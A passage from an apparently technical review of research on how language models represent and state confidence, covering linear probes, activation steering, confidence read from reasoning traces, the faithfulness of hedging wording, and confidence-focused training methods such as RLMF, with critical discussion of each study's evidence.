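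A linear probe defines a direction in activation space, so two probes can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the probes for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes the two separately, and that overconfidence is a failure to read out information the model has.

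The geometry alone doesn't establish that the model represents stated confidence and accuracy separately. If two features of the activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads one and a probe that reads the other can make identical predictions, even though their directions are at right angles. The paper also takes the average activation for high stated confidence minus the average for low, does the same for accuracy, and compares the two differences. Their cosine reached +0.26 under the confidence-only prompt, so the directions partly agreed.

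The cosine fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both an answer and a confidence. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for confidence. However, they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result therefore shows an effect of asking for both, and it doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' evidence that written reasoning can improve calibration.

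The stronger part of the study is a causal test called steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it generates text. To find the direction, the researchers used 11 prompts to make the model state high or low confidence about the same question, then took the average difference in activations. On MATH, adding the direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. A direction from MATH also worked on TriviaQA, where it raised Llama's average from 24% to 77% or lowered it to 6%, but it raised Qwen's only from 59% to 64% or lowered it to 53%. Directions from base models also shifted the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions.

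Miao and Ungar then combined the two parts, using the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steering the model's stated confidence toward it. On MATH, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These are roughly 4-fold, 11-fold and 3-fold reductions, although the paper summarises them as 4-fold to 7-fold.

This shows that the probe's estimate contains information missing from the unsteered number, and that steering can make a model write a chosen number. It doesn't show that the model uses its own accuracy signal when stating confidence, because the probe transfers the information from that signal to the stated number. Software could print the probe's estimate without steering, which would also avoid generating 50 confidence statements per question.

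### Confidence that a reader can infer from the text

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, argue that stated confidence comes mainly from what the model has written. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model distilled from DeepSeek R1, on 270 factual and mathematical questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning, barely above chance, and 0.851 with reasoning traces of about 3,400 tokens.

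On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so better answers don't explain all of the improvement.

They then gave the traces to a separate reader, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers each trace mentioned and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to choose each one. The entropy of those estimates, used as a measure of the reader's uncertainty, predicted whether DeepSeek's answer was right with an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the AUROC of DeepSeek's stated confidence.

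The reader had no access to DeepSeek's activations, so it must have relied on the text. Anyone can see doubt in a trace that switches from Cambridge to London and back to Cambridge as Charles Babbage's birthplace. This would also explain why, in Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment, removing the alternatives from a trace made the stated confidence much less calibrated. If stated confidence mostly summarises the trace, it can be useful without any special access to the model's internal state.

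Podolak and Verma go further and infer that the model has no accessible internal uncertainty until it writes out alternatives. Their results don't require this:

- The rank correlation between the reader's uncertainty and DeepSeek's confidence was 0.57. The two scores were about equally good at finding errors, but they often ordered the answers differently, so the reader didn't simply recover DeepSeek's number.
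- GPT-4o-mini may know some of the answers itself, which could influence how it reads a trace.
- Miao and Ungar's probe predicted accuracy before the model had written anything. Their models were smaller and different, but the result shows that information about correctness can exist without a trace.

Both findings could be true if the activations contain information that the model can't put into a number until it has written more. Miao and Ungar also cite work by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models store a confidence signal near the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues also found that this signal contains more than token probabilities. A direct test would be to train a probe on DeepSeek's activations from before it reasons, then compare that probe with the reader on the same questions.

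### The wording of reasoning traces

If people read a trace for signs of doubt, its wording should match the model's internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* tested whether the two match at each step of the trace. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how decisive each step sounded, and the researchers compared that score with three estimates of internal confidence. One used token probabilities, one combined token probabilities with activations from successive steps, and one resampled each step to see whether its content reappeared.

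The three estimates differed on the same traces. Across steps, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the token-probability estimate, 0.21 with the activation-based one and 0.16 with resampling. For QwQ-32B, cMFG\* was 0.76, 0.73 and 0.67 respectively, no better than constant medium decisiveness could achieve. The scores also depend on scaling. Raw token-probability values have no upper limit, so the researchers divided them by 8 and capped the result at 1. A different divisor would change the measured gap.

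On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the wording of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model matched its internal confidence on average, but both were far too high for its accuracy. The model was right only 6% of the time. The average decisiveness of its wording was 0.68, and the three estimates of its internal confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.73.

The study also compared two instruction-tuned models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. In the table, internal confidence is the estimate based on the model's activations, and SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level questions.

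| Model and test | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | cMFG\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

Reasoning training made the models sound more hesitant while their internal confidence hardly changed. But a model may write "wait" in a trace to start a check rather than to report doubt. If so, the drop in faithfulness shows that trace wording is a poor guide to internal confidence, and is little evidence about the number a model states when asked. Prompting the models to express their uncertainty faithfully left average cMFG\* almost unchanged.

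### What confidence training changes inside the model

Guo and colleagues compared the internal effects of their two kinds of training. Training for a final confidence lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. The trained model was right 35.8% of the time, so always stating 35.8% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.230. The model's lower score shows that its confidence contained information about which answers were right.

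The researchers used a logit lens to see where this information came from. This method applies the model's output layer to the activations of earlier layers to show which token they make most likely. Before training, the model ended with most of the probability on high-confidence digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted probability toward low digits for many of the wrong answers.

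They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how much training had changed the activations. CKA compares how two models arrange the same set of examples relative to one another, and a value of 1 means the same arrangement. After confidence training, CKA with the original model stayed near 1 in every layer. After marker training, it fell progressively in the later layers. The two kinds of training had changed the parameters by similar amounts and in similar places.

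Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence training sharpened a structure the model already had, while marker training built a new internal state. Their probe supports the first claim, because it already identified 86% of wrong answers in the untrained model. CKA is weaker support because it mostly reflects the largest differences between examples, so a new confidence signal along one minor direction could leave it almost unchanged. The researchers also altered activations to test causes, but only at a single token position, and they treat those results as suggestive.

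If the conclusion is right, confidence training can't add much information beyond what the model's activations already contain. It could teach a model to report uncertainty that its activations already represent, but self-consistent errors with no internal sign of uncertainty would remain.

### Training for faithfulness directly

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLMF, a training method from Yale University and Google Research. The model writes a confidence after each sentence, and the main reward is higher when these numbers are close to the model's own rates of agreement across samples, rather than to its correctness as in ordinary calibration training. Smaller rewards cover correctness, ordinary calibration and format.

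RLMF also asks the model to judge how faithful its own numbers were. Let $F_{\text{gold}}$ be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within a set distance of the agreement rate, and $F_{\text{pred}}$ the model's guess at that share. The quality of the guess is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

Training uses a version of GRPO in which a response's advantage is its reward minus the group average. Write $f$ for the faithfulness reward, $o$ for the sum of the others, and $\bar f$ and $\bar o$ for their group averages. The advantage becomes

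$$A = (o - \bar o) + \begin{cases}(f - \bar f)(1 + Z) & \text{if } f > \bar f\\ f - \bar f & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a response has a faithfulness reward 0.2 above average, and three of its four sentences have faithful numbers. If the model guesses 0.75, then $Z = 1$ and the 0.2 becomes 0.4. If it guesses 0.25, then $Z = 0.75$ and the 0.2 becomes 0.35.

Because the formula squares the error, a guess that is off by 0.5 still multiplies the 0.2 by 1.75. The extra weight disappears only when the guess is off by 1, for example when every number is faithful and the model guesses that none is. The difference from standard training may therefore come more from the extra weight on above-average faithfulness than from the accuracy of the guesses.

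Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested on ten datasets. Half of the training examples were those the model rated most faithful, and half were those it rated least faithful. "Standard" in the table means reinforcement learning with the same rewards but without the $Z$ scaling.

| Model | Training | cMFG\* | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
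| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

RLMF clearly improved faithfulness, raising scores well above the 0.75 that a model could reach on the full range by always stating 50% confidence. The paper's headline gain of up to 63% over standard training comes from Qwen, where standard training failed. The gain for Llama is 9%. Frontier models prompted to hedge faithfully scored lower, with 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.61 for GPT-5, but those scores measure the confidence expressed in their wording rather than in stated numbers.

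The Brier score here compares correctness with the agreement among samples, not with the stated confidence. Llama's score was worse after RLMF than after standard training, and worse than the 0.24 a constant forecast would get. RLMF taught Llama to report its agreement more faithfully than standard training did, but that agreement predicted correctness less well than after standard training, though still better than in the original model.

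In an optional second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the response, replacing the numbers with hedging phrases. Faithfulness hardly changed, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Because this second model chooses the hedges according to a fixed scale, developers can adapt the style to different readers without retraining.

### Words compared with probes

Anyone can read a stated confidence, including users of commercial models who have no access to activations. But words express confidence imprecisely. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more serious, and speakers hedge out of politeness as well as doubt. Percentages can also be imprecise, because people often use multiples of five as approximations.

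A probe gives a continuous score at any point in a trace without asking the model to write anything, which is why RLCM uses one. It requires access to the model's activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and it has to be retrained when the model changes. Its scores can also be inaccurate on new material without any sign that they are. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the MATH probe's scores were off by an average of 28 percentage points on AIME.

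Stated confidence often transfers badly too, as RLCR's results outside its training data showed, so poor transfer alone is not a reason to choose it over a probe. A probe tested on the same kind of task is usually the better signal for deciding when to stop or retrieve inside a system that the developer controls. A stated number is more useful to a person reading an answer if the developer has checked it against accuracy, because even a perfectly faithful report of the model's internal state can repeat the model's mistake.
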